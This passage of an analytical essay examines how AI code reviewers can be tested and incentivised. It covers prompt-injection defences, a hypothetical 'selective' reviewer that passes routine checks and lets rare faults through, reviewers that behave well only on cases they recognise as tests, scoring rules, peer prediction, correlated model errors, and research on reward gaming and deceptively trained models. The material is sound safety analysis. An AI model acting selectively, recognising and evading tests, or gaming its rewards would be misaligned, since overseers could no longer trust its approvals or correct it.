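To counter this threat, Vercel strips invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions to the model, never lets the model approve changes from first-time contributors, and requires a human review for protected files and for any change to 100 or more files. Vercel describes the worst result of a successful attack as the automatic approval of one low-risk change, but it would be worse if the attacker got the model to label a high-risk change low-risk. Even without an attack, the model flags only 92% of security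 changes as high-risk, so some end up in the low-risk group.

### A reviewer that fails only when it matters

A bookkeeper who plans to steal once the account is large enough will keep accurate books until then, so the record will look the same as an honest colleague's.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a longer record doesn't help. Suppose a team thinks there is an 89% chance that its new reviewer is reliable, meaning that its approvals never fail, and a 10% chance that it is sloppy, meaning that 1% of its approvals fail. The team gives the remaining 1% to the chance that the reviewer is selective, meaning that it is as good as the reliable reviewer on routine work but willing to let a fault through in rare cases where it has a reason to. The reviewer then approves 1,000 routine changes without a failure. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting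 probability by the chance that such a reviewer would produce this record, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Kind of reviewer | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 89% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Sloppy | 10% | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| Selective | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The record makes a sloppy reviewer very unlikely. It makes a selective one slightly more likely, because the probability the sloppy reviewer lost is divided among the remaining kinds. A million more routine approvals would leave the probability of a selective reviewer at 1.1%. The starting figures are invented, but whatever figures we start with, the record can't change the odds between two kinds of reviewer that behave identically on every case in it.

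A record of approvals can expose a selective reviewer only if it includes cases that matter to that reviewer. If one change in 10,000 were such a case, a record of 1,000 approvals would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and somebody would still have to notice the fault. If good conduct also earned the reviewer more important work, a selective reviewer would have a reason to behave well until that work arrived.

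None of this is evidence that any particular model is selective. But researchers take the possibility seriously when they study untrusted monitors, which are AI models that check other models' work even though the monitors' own motives are uncertain.

### Planted faults

A team can plant faults instead of waiting for real ones. It takes a sound change, adds a known fault, sends the change to the reviewer along with ordinary work, and records whether the reviewer objects. The test must also include sound changes, or a reviewer could pass by blocking everything. GitHub tests Copilot's reviewer on known problems in this way, and also uses signals from real pull requests. The Claude Code team's tests from past incidents work on the same principle.

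Testing the reviewer with planted faults takes far fewer cases than tracking its record on ordinary changes. Suppose 1% of proposed changes contain a serious fault. To let through fewer than one faulty change in every 100,000 proposals, the reviewer must miss fewer than one fault in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the team can show this if the reviewer catches 3,000 planted faults without a miss. With ordinary changes, it would need 300,000 without a failure. The team also knows which changes contain planted faults, so it doesn't have to wait for somebody to notice the harm from a miss.

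The result holds only for faults like the planted ones. Engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of or already experienced, and the most dangerous kind may be one that nobody has imagined. If a test comes from an incident in a public project, the solution may be in the model's training data. A team that keeps adjusting its reviewer to raise its score on a fixed set of tests will partly be fitting it to those tests, so the team also needs to test it on faults that it didn't use when making the adjustments.

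A reviewer that is careful only when it suspects a test is a harder problem, because it can catch every planted fault that it recognises as a test. Faults planted in a practice repository with no customers are easy to recognise. Faults planted in live work are harder to tell from real ones, but the team then needs a way to stop the change from shipping if the reviewer approves it.

The planted fault also has to be one the reviewer would want to let through, and the team may not know which faults those are. If the team guesses right, a selective reviewer has to be very good at recognising tests to avoid being caught. One that recognises 95% of them has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 tests without letting a fault pass, but one that recognises 99.9% has about a 90% chance. The reviewer could also behave well whenever a case might be a test. It would then pass every test, but it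 would also have to behave well on any real work it couldn't tell from a test.

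## Scoring rules that reward an honest verdict

An approval looks the same whether the reviewer was 99.9% or 80% sure of the change. A team could learn more if the reviewer also stated a probability that the change was sound, but the reviewer might then exaggerate to please the author or look competent. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalizes people according to how their stated probabilities compare with what happened. The score is also a stake if it is worth something to the reviewer. The rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

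### Brier and logarithmic scores

The obvious penalty, the distance between the reviewer's stated probability and the outcome, encourages exaggeration. Suppose a sound change counts as 1 and a faulty one as 0, and the reviewer believes that a change has a 90% chance of being sound. If it says 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 for a sound change and 0.9 for a faulty one, or 0.18 on average. If it claims to be certain that the change is sound, the average penalty is only 0.10.

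The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the distance. An honest 0.9 now costs 0.09 on average, while 0.8 and 1 each cost 0.10. In general, if the reviewer believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term depends only on how uncertain the reviewer is. Misreporting adds (*q* − *p*)², which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the reviewer always does best under this rule by reporting honestly.

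A reviewer needs more than honesty to earn a low penalty, however. In a company where 90% of changes are sound, it could say 90% every time without reading anything. It would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it proves right, but its reviews would be useless. Its average penalty would be 0.09 per change. Suppose a careful read catches 80% of faults and raises no false alarms. The reviewer can then say 0% when it finds a fault and about 98% when it doesn't, which cuts the average penalty to about 0.02. If the read costs $40, it is worth doing once each point of penalty costs the reviewer about $570. The team can therefore get more effort by multiplying every penalty by the same number, and the reviewer still does best by reporting its true confidence.

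The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln *q* if the change is sound and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is faulty. It differs most from the Brier score when a reviewer is nearly certain. If a reviewer believes that a change has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%, the average Brier penalty rises by only 1%, but the average logarithmic penalty rises by about 65%. The difference between one failure in 100 and one in 10,000 can easily decide whether a change should ship, so the logarithmic score suits high-stakes approvals better in this respect.

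The logarithmic rule's drawback is that its penalty has no upper limit, so a reviewer who claims certainty and is wrong owes an infinite amount, which nobody can collect. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, compared the two kinds of rule in a model where raters' errors follow a normal distribution. For the same effort, logarithmic payments varied about a fifth less, which makes it easier to tell good raters from bad ones after a few trials. But the payments had an infinite range, and the researchers doubted that the rule would suit raters who can't pay large penalties.

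The missing limit can also distort which answer a model chooses to give. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses scoring rules as training rewards, adding a point for a correct answer to a score for stated confidence. With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. With the Brier score, the same attempt earns 0.25 on average, more than the deliberately wrong answer.

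### When a probability is high enough to approve

A merge needs a yes or a no. If a good approval earns *a*, a bad one costs *b*, and a rejection earns nothing, then approving is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. That is at least zero when

*p* ≥ *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose a working change is worth $100 to a company and a broken one costs it $9,900. The threshold for approval is then 9,900/10,000, or 0.99. A reviewer who is 98% sure the change works should not approve it without further checks, because approval would lose the company $100 on average. At 99.5%, approval would gain $50 on average. If a $40 test would reveal any fault, the reviewer who is 98% sure could run it and approve the change only if it passes, which would gain the company $58 on average.

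A mistake in a change to a help page might cost only $100, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. It therefore makes sense for the reviewer to state a probability and the team to set a threshold for each kind of work. The reviewer doesn't need an estimate of what an outage costs, and the team can change the threshold without retraining the reviewer.

A team could also base the reviewer's pay only on its verdicts, at a hundredth of the company's own stakes, by paying it $1 for a good approval and charging it $99 for a bad one. This is also a scoring rule. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem has a proper scoring rule under which information is worth the same as in the original problem. The rule here is not strictly proper, because a reviewer who is 99.1% sure and one who is 99.9% sure both approve and have no reason to reveal the difference.

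But payment by verdict gives reviewers a stronger incentive not to exaggerate when doing so would change the verdict. Suppose a reviewer is 98.5% sure but wants to say 99% to get a friend's change approved. That approval would lose the company $50 on average. Under a Brier penalty of $1,000 per point, the exaggeration would cost the reviewer an average of 2.5 cents. Under the $1 and $99 scheme it would cost an average of 50 cents, even though the largest possible charge is much smaller. The second sum is 20 times as large, though neither would deter someone with much to gain from the approval.

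The reviewer's ratio of reward to penalty has to match the company's. If the reviewer earns one cent for a good approval and still loses $99 for a bad one, the confidence it needs to approve a change rises to 0.9999, and it will block many changes the company would want. Many human reviewers face similar incentives, since people remember who approved a change that caused an outage but rarely thank anyone for approving one that worked.

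### Why it can pay to reject everything

Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, a reviewer who rejects a change usually doesn't learn whether it would have worked, because the author revises it or gives up.

Suppose a team applies the Brier penalty to its reviewer only for changes the reviewer approves. If the reviewer is 95% sure of a change and says so, its expected penalty for approving is 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05, from the formula above). Rejecting the change carries no penalty, because there is no outcome to score. Even at 99.9% confidence, the expected penalty for approving is about 0.001. The reviewer therefore does best to reject every change it isn't completely certain about. Even an excellent reviewer is rarely certain, so in practice it would reject nearly everything.

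Counting each rejected change as a failure wouldn't fix the problem, because every rejection would then look correct. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a student. If the committee judged members by whether their ratings matched the outcome, this member could always score perfectly by giving a negative rating.

A bonus for each approval works better. To set the approval threshold at *t*, the team can award *t*(1 − *t*) points per approval and require a stated probability of at least *t*. For a threshold of 0.99, the bonus is 0.0099 points. A reviewer who is exactly 99% sure then breaks even by approving. A more confident reviewer does better to approve, and a less confident one does better to reject.

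This rule gives a lone reviewer the right incentive to approve, but it reveals little about the rejections. A reviewer scores zero for rejecting a change whether it thinks the chance of success is 20% or 98%, so it has no reason to report that number honestly. If it rejects a third of all changes, the team can't tell whether it is spotting real problems or being too cautious. The team also can't use the stated probabilities to predict the effect of lowering the approval threshold.

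### Testing a random share of rejected work

Economists and computer scientists ran into the same problem with decision markets, where experts take turns predicting what would happen under each of several options, and someone then chooses one. Each expert can revise the current forecast and earns money for improving it. Only the forecasts about the chosen option can be checked against an actual outcome.

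*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing for the better forecast about A. The expert can do better by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A, the weaker candidate, and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

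According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that a decision maker can get a single expert to reveal the best option honestly. But if the decision maker consults a series of experts and always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every expert.

The fix is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide each score by that chance. If an option has a 5% chance, its score counts 20 times as much when it is chosen. On average the chance and the multiplier cancel, so experts gain nothing by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues proved that this works with any strictly proper scoring rule, and that a market can't be strictly proper if some option has no chance of being chosen.

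For code review, this means testing a random sample of the rejected changes. Suppose the team tests 5% of them and multiplies the Brier penalty on those by 20. A reviewer that is 95% sure a change is good has an expected penalty of 0.0475 if it approves the change. If it rejects the change but still states 95%, the expected penalty is the same, 0.05 × 20 × 0.0475 = 0.0475. Rejecting a change no longer lowers the expected penalty, so the reviewer has the same reason to be honest about the changes it rejects as about those it approves.

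Rare tests make the penalties very uneven. Suppose the reviewer rejects a change but gives it a 60% chance of being sound. At $1,000 per penalty point, that forecast costs the reviewer $240 on average, however many rejections the team tests. But if the team tests only 1% of them, the reviewer usually pays nothing and occasionally pays as much as $36,000. Chen and colleagues showed that the worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of a test approaches zero. In their market the loss falls on whoever runs it, but here it falls on the reviewer, who may be unable to pay. The result also assumes that people care only about their average payoff, and most people would turn down a job with a small chance of a $36,000 bill. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that would move this kind of risk from the market's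 creator to a third party.

Testing rejected changes also costs money. If the only way to test one is to ship it, and half of them are broken, each test costs the company $4,900 on average at the stakes above, so testing 50 of 1,000 would cost $245,000. Chen and colleagues conceded that a manager who promises to hire the worse candidate now and then is "simply not credible". A software team's promise to test some rejected changes is more believable because the team can run them in a copy of the system with no customers, or pay an expert to spend a few hours on each. At $300 per check, 50 checks would cost $15,000. But the reviewer would then have to predict what the check will find, so it would face no penalty for missing a fault that the check can't detect.

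Planted faults avoid most of this expense, within the limits described earlier. The team already knows the right verdict on a change with a planted fault, and on an old change that has worked for years, so it can score the reviewer on either verdict.

Having several reviewers can also supply some of the randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers people who report on whether borrowers will repay. If they report without seeing each other's answers, nobody knows in advance which loans will go ahead. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty replaces the deliberate lottery. If a team merges any change that two of its three reviewers approve, a reviewer who rejects a change may be outvoted, and that reviewer's forecast can then be tested on the merged change. This is very unlikely to happen if the reviewers nearly always agree.

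Software can learn from scores of this kind. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated programs that each had part of the information needed to make a choice and were given the result of only the chosen option. The programs learned to solve the problem from strictly proper decision scores. But they were simple learners built to improve their scores, so the study leaves open how a general-purpose model would behave.

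### Scoring reviewers against each other

Sometimes no test will settle whether an approval was right. Reviewers may disagree about whether code will be easy to maintain, for example, and a security hole may stay hidden for as long as the program is in use. Miller and colleagues introduced peer prediction, which scores each reviewer against another reviewer's report instead of the truth.

The simplest way to score two reviewers against each other is to pay them whenever they agree, but this can discourage them from honestly reporting a fault. In an example adapted from Miller and colleagues, half of all changes are sound, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with 85% of sound changes and 45% of faulty ones. Suppose Ann finds a fault in a change that Ben also reviews. She might be mistaken, or Ben might miss the fault, and by Bayes' rule he has a 54% chance of reporting the change as clean.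 Ann is therefore more likely to be paid for agreeing with him if she also reports it as clean.

Peer prediction turns her report into a forecast:

1. Ann and Ben read the change separately and send in sealed reports, "clean" or "faulty".
2. The system works out what Ann's report implies about Ben's. If she says "clean", Ben has a 71% chance of saying "clean". If she says "faulty", he has a 54% chance.
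3. The system opens Ben's report and gives Ann the logarithmic score for that forecast.
4. It then scores Ben in the same way, using his report to forecast hers.

If Ben is honest, Ann's average penalties are as follows.

| What Ann found | Penalty if she reports "clean" | Penalty if she reports "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| A fault | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Ann loses less by being honest in both cases. A report of "faulty" commits her only to the view that Ben is less likely than usual to say "clean", not to a prediction that he will agree. She doesn't have to do the calculations, but she has to trust the system to do them correctly and Ben to be honest.

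The incentive to read the change is weaker. If Ann skips the reading and always says "clean", her average penalty rises by only about 0.024, so the system has to charge roughly $1,700 per point to make a $40 read worthwhile. That is about four times what it would have to charge if it could score her forecast against the truth. Miller and colleagues mention that moderators on the website Slashdot, who earned points for rating comments, sometimes entered ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments.

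Honesty is also only one possible outcome. If Ann and Ben both rubber-stamp every change, reporting "clean" without reading anything, each pays 0.34 per change, compared with an average of 0.63 when both are honest. With three or more reviewers, the system can turn their scores into payments among themselves that always total zero. Rubber-stamping then brings them no extra money, but it still saves them the work of reading.

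Miller and colleagues' version requires knowing how common faults are and how often reviewers miss them. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, doesn't need this information. It also asks reviewers to predict how others will answer, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the group expects 15% of reviewers to report a fault and 30% do, those who reported it earn a bonus.

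Multi-task methods compare reviewers across many changes. In their basic form, they take the rate at which two reviewers agree on the same change and subtract the rate at which their reports on different changes match. If Ann and Ben are honest, they agree on the same change 62.5% of the time, and Ann's report on one change matches Ben's report on another 54.5% of the time by chance, so their score is 0.08. If they always say "clean", both rates are 100% and they score zero. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods from Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013 to versions that need weaker assumptions.

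Hossain and colleagues still decided against peer prediction for their own market, because the people checking evidence could also have bets on the result. Peer prediction's guarantees no longer hold once a reviewer gains from a particular verdict. They chose an AI judge instead, with disputes in which people put up money, which is closer to a deposit than to a scoring rule.

Peer prediction has had some success with language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored one model's answer by how much it helped a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied the correct answers.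 Having a 7-billion-parameter judge grade the answers directly worked less well.

This is encouraging for work that nobody can check, but the conditions were favourable. The scores came from four copies of the same model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. The theory also covers the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues call collusion a challenging problem that needs more research.

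### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Peer prediction assumes that once the true state of a change is fixed, knowing that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another did. If that assumption fails, the method can penalize a reviewer for being right. Suppose Ann spots the wrong time unit in the product cache and knows that Ben misses unit errors 95% of the time. Her average penalty is 0.62 if she reports the fault but 0.39 if she hides it, because Ben will almost certainly say "clean".

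Multi-task methods have the same weakness. If half of all changes are longer than 200 lines, both reviewers could call every long change faulty and every short one clean. Their verdicts would always match on the same change and would match half the time on different changes, so they would score 0.5, far above the 0.08 they would get by reading the code. They wouldn't have to conspire, since two copies of a model could easily share such a habit from training.

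*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models and found that they make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

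Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a well-written test has wrong answers that tempt everybody. Code review also differs from a multiple-choice test because a reviewer can only approve or reject a change. Two reviewers who are both wrong about a change therefore always agree, so the important measure is how often both are wrong about the same change.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured that more directly. They asked models to judge fixed claims as true or false and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

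*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one reviewer misses 10% of faults, another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.5% of faults. If the better reviewer misses only faults that the other also misses, the figure is 5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' text answers, it is 2.1%. A second reviewer still helps, but four times as many faults get past the pair as the team would expect from independent reviewers.

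Choosing models from different families didn't help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered more, so a team choosing a second reviewer should consider how many faults it finds before which company made it.

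Adding many more reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ*, a standard formula puts the number of independent votes at

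*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges amounted to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the majority's. The models are also older than today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the pattern Kim and colleagues found gives little reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be more independent.

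A team can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A team could test a reviewer the same way, with the claims that a page crashes when a product is missing and that it doesn't. The test can't catch a reviewer that gets both claims wrong, because its answers are still consistent, and a model trained to be consistent will make mostly errors of that kind. To measure those errors, the team needs some cases where it knows the truth, and it can use the same cases to score the reviewers directly.

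### The reviewer has to want the score

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to get a high score, but it doesn't make anyone want a high score. All these results therefore depend on an assumption about motives. Chen and colleagues assume that experts try to maximise their average score and have no other interest in the decision. Miller and colleagues assume that raters value each additional point equally.

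With people, this assumption is often safe enough. They want money, and many will also work for points that can't buy anything, as Miller and colleagues note of chess and bridge players. But even a proper scoring rule fails if the reviewer has more to gain from a dishonest verdict. At $1,000 per point, the Brier penalty on a single approval cannot exceed $1,000. A reviewer who would gain $5,000 from letting a particular fault through could pay the maximum penalty every time and still come out ahead. A selective reviewer like the one described earlier, accurate on everything except the few cases it cares about, would still have an excellent average score.

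Scoring rules assume that a reviewer's behaviour depends on the score it expects, which may not hold for a model. A team can tell a model that its verdicts will receive Brier scores, and can calculate those scores correctly for years. The averages would be useful evidence of how well the model judges, whatever its motives. But if the expected score doesn't affect the model's behaviour, scoring gives it no reason to read the next change more carefully, even if the team multiplies the penalty by ten.

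## Training rewards as the reviewer's stake

A team can use its scores to change a model, so the scores affect the model even if it has no desire for a high one. Most large language models first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the stored parameters that determine how it behaves, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score a training reward, though the model doesn't receive anything it could keep.

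### How a reward changes a reviewer

Suppose a team trains a reviewer on the change that set the product cache to 60 milliseconds by mistake. The model reviews the change eight times, with some randomness in each attempt. In three attempts it looks up how the cache measures time, finds the mistake and rejects the change. In the other five it reads only the diff and approves. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.375. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with that average. It makes the steps in the three successful attempts, including the unit lookup, slightly more likely, and the steps in the other five slightly less likely. After many thousands of such reviews, the model checks units far more often.

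None of this requires the model to know about the reward or want it. Peas have no interest in being sweet, but a gardener who saves seed only from the sweetest ones will get sweeter peas.

The method can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. If the model approves the change in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing. Training also strengthens habits that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulated learner that was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If a reviewer's correct verdicts in training tend to come with long explanations, the reviewer will probably learn to write long explanations, which readers could mistake for care.

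### Does this count as a stake?

Training rewards don't give an AI reviewer a stake in the ordinary sense, because training is normally over by the time the model approves a real change. A bad approval doesn't change the model's weights or bring it any penalty. Training is more like an apprenticeship than like liability, and the reason to trust the model's approval is evidence that the training worked.

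But a stake is useful because it rewards care, and training can do something similar. Suppose the team takes away *L* points when it catches the reviewer approving a faulty change, and *c* points for the extra computation in a careful read. Careful attempts then score better on average when (*d* − *f*)*L* is greater than *c*. This is the same as the diligence condition, except that training rewards care by making it more common. The team can also make *L* as large as it likes, whereas a human reviewer can lose only what they have.

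Calling the reward a stake is harmless unless people conclude that the reviewer has something to lose when it reviews a change. A person with a real stake can notice that a change could ruin the company and slow down, whereas a trained reviewer will slow down only if its training produced a habit of doing so that extends to changes of that kind.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The standard reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns as little as a mistake, so models learn to guess. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to discourage overconfidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

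*R* = *correctness* − (*q* − *correctness*)²,

where *correctness* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 earns an average reward of 0.81, while stating 0.5 earns 0.65. If the chance is 50%, stating 0.9 earns an average of 0.09 and stating 0.5 earns 0.25.

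Since the Brier score is proper, stating honest confidence maximizes the model's expected reward for any given answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated, but its reward is zero, which is less than the average reward for any answer that might be right.

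This works because the Brier penalty has an upper limit. With the logarithmic penalty, which is unlimited, a deliberately wrong answer can be the better choice on hard questions. A bigger bonus for right answers doesn't fully fix this, because the penalty still outweighs the bonus when *p* is small enough.

In code review, the formula would also reward effort, since careful reading leads to more correct verdicts. But it treats missing a fault and blocking a sound change as equally bad, so the company still has to choose its own confidence threshold for approval.

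Damani and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the useful paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and trivia. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

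| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one point. But good calibration doesn't mean the model could tell which of its answers were right. Its average Brier penalty was 0.21, and it would have been about 0.235 if the model had stated 62% confidence every time. The model had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

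The improvement also carried over only partly to other kinds of question. Confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, so a team couldn't sensibly apply a 99% approval threshold. If a reviewer were trained on web applications, its confidence might be similarly unreliable on payment systems.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used RLCR to train three models on mathematics. Calibration again improved greatly, but accuracy on mathematics was 0.6, 2 and 7.4 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. The two larger drops were bigger than the one in the HotpotQA experiment. On other kinds of question, the calibration error was still between 0.20 and 0.28.

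Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses points if its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses points for confidence in the reasoning. This cut the error on other kinds of question to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in two of the three models. But the extra penalties make the rule improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is 90% sure of its answer earns the most by stating about 83%. That may correct an overconfident model, but it would push a well-calibrated one to understate its confidence.

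All these models are small by current standards, and they answered questions that have known answers. Pull requests seldom come with an answer key.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It comments on pull requests. OpenAI hasn't published the exact reward, but the aim was to produce comments that maximise

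*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking any comment takes $15 of a developer's time, and a false alarm does another $50 of damage because developers start to ignore the tool. A comment is then worth making if it is at least about 43% likely to be correct.

A reviewer that reports every suspicion will find a large share of the real faults (high recall), but many of its comments will be wrong (low precision). OpenAI put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall, since developers tend to bypass a noisy reviewer. Letting the model read the whole repository and run code improved both. Further training for code review made its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

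OpenAI's balance makes sense when a person still has to approve the change, but it may be wrong for a reviewer that approves changes itself. If a correct comment saves only $100 because a human approver would have caught half of those faults anyway, it saves $200 without the human, and the break-even chance falls from 43% to 26%. The reviewer should then raise many doubts it was previously right to leave out. A team that turns a trained commenter into an approver should therefore adjust the model's instructions or retrain it, even if its comments have been excellent.

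By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. These are good results for precision, but they don't include the faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which is more relevant to approval, but it gave no numbers.

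Codex both writes and reviews code, so training might teach it to write code that its own reviews don't catch. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this directly. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. The researchers took the small difference as a sign that oversight had not weakened much. But in a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share when the code was human-written, which is at least a reason to keep checking.

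### The grader's mistakes and the wait for results

If the grader is wrong in a consistent way, training teaches the reviewer the same mistake. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge its reviewer's comments found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code wasn't theirs. Owners of the code can struggle too. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls more than one comment that seemed wrong until an hour of digging showed the model was right. If the first impression had been used as a training reward, the reviewer would have learned to leave out a correct warning.

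According to Trębacz, data from everyday use can provide additional training signals, and OpenAI collects data on reactions and on whether authors change their code. This data is plentiful and reflects real work, but much of it comes from people who want their changes merged. A reviewer trained to earn their thumbs-up would resemble an auditor whose client chooses and pays it. The auditor at least knows about the conflict of interest and can resist it, whereas training could build the code authors' preferences into the reviewer.

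A grader that rewards alarming findings causes the opposite problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for bad behaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rosu and Wang then planted a hidden behaviour in each target model and gave an all-or-nothing reward, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

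Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, and when half the training cases had nothing to find. The auditor, a version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then slightly beat the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0, with very few false accusations. A code reviewer trained only on faulty changes would probably also learn to see faults everywhere, so its training needs plenty of correct changes.

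The usual scores may not reveal that training has gone wrong. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four deliberately flawed settings. Among other things, models learned to overstate their confidence in their answers and to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, the shortcut became more common while normal performance stayed the same or improved, and further training could spread some shortcuts.

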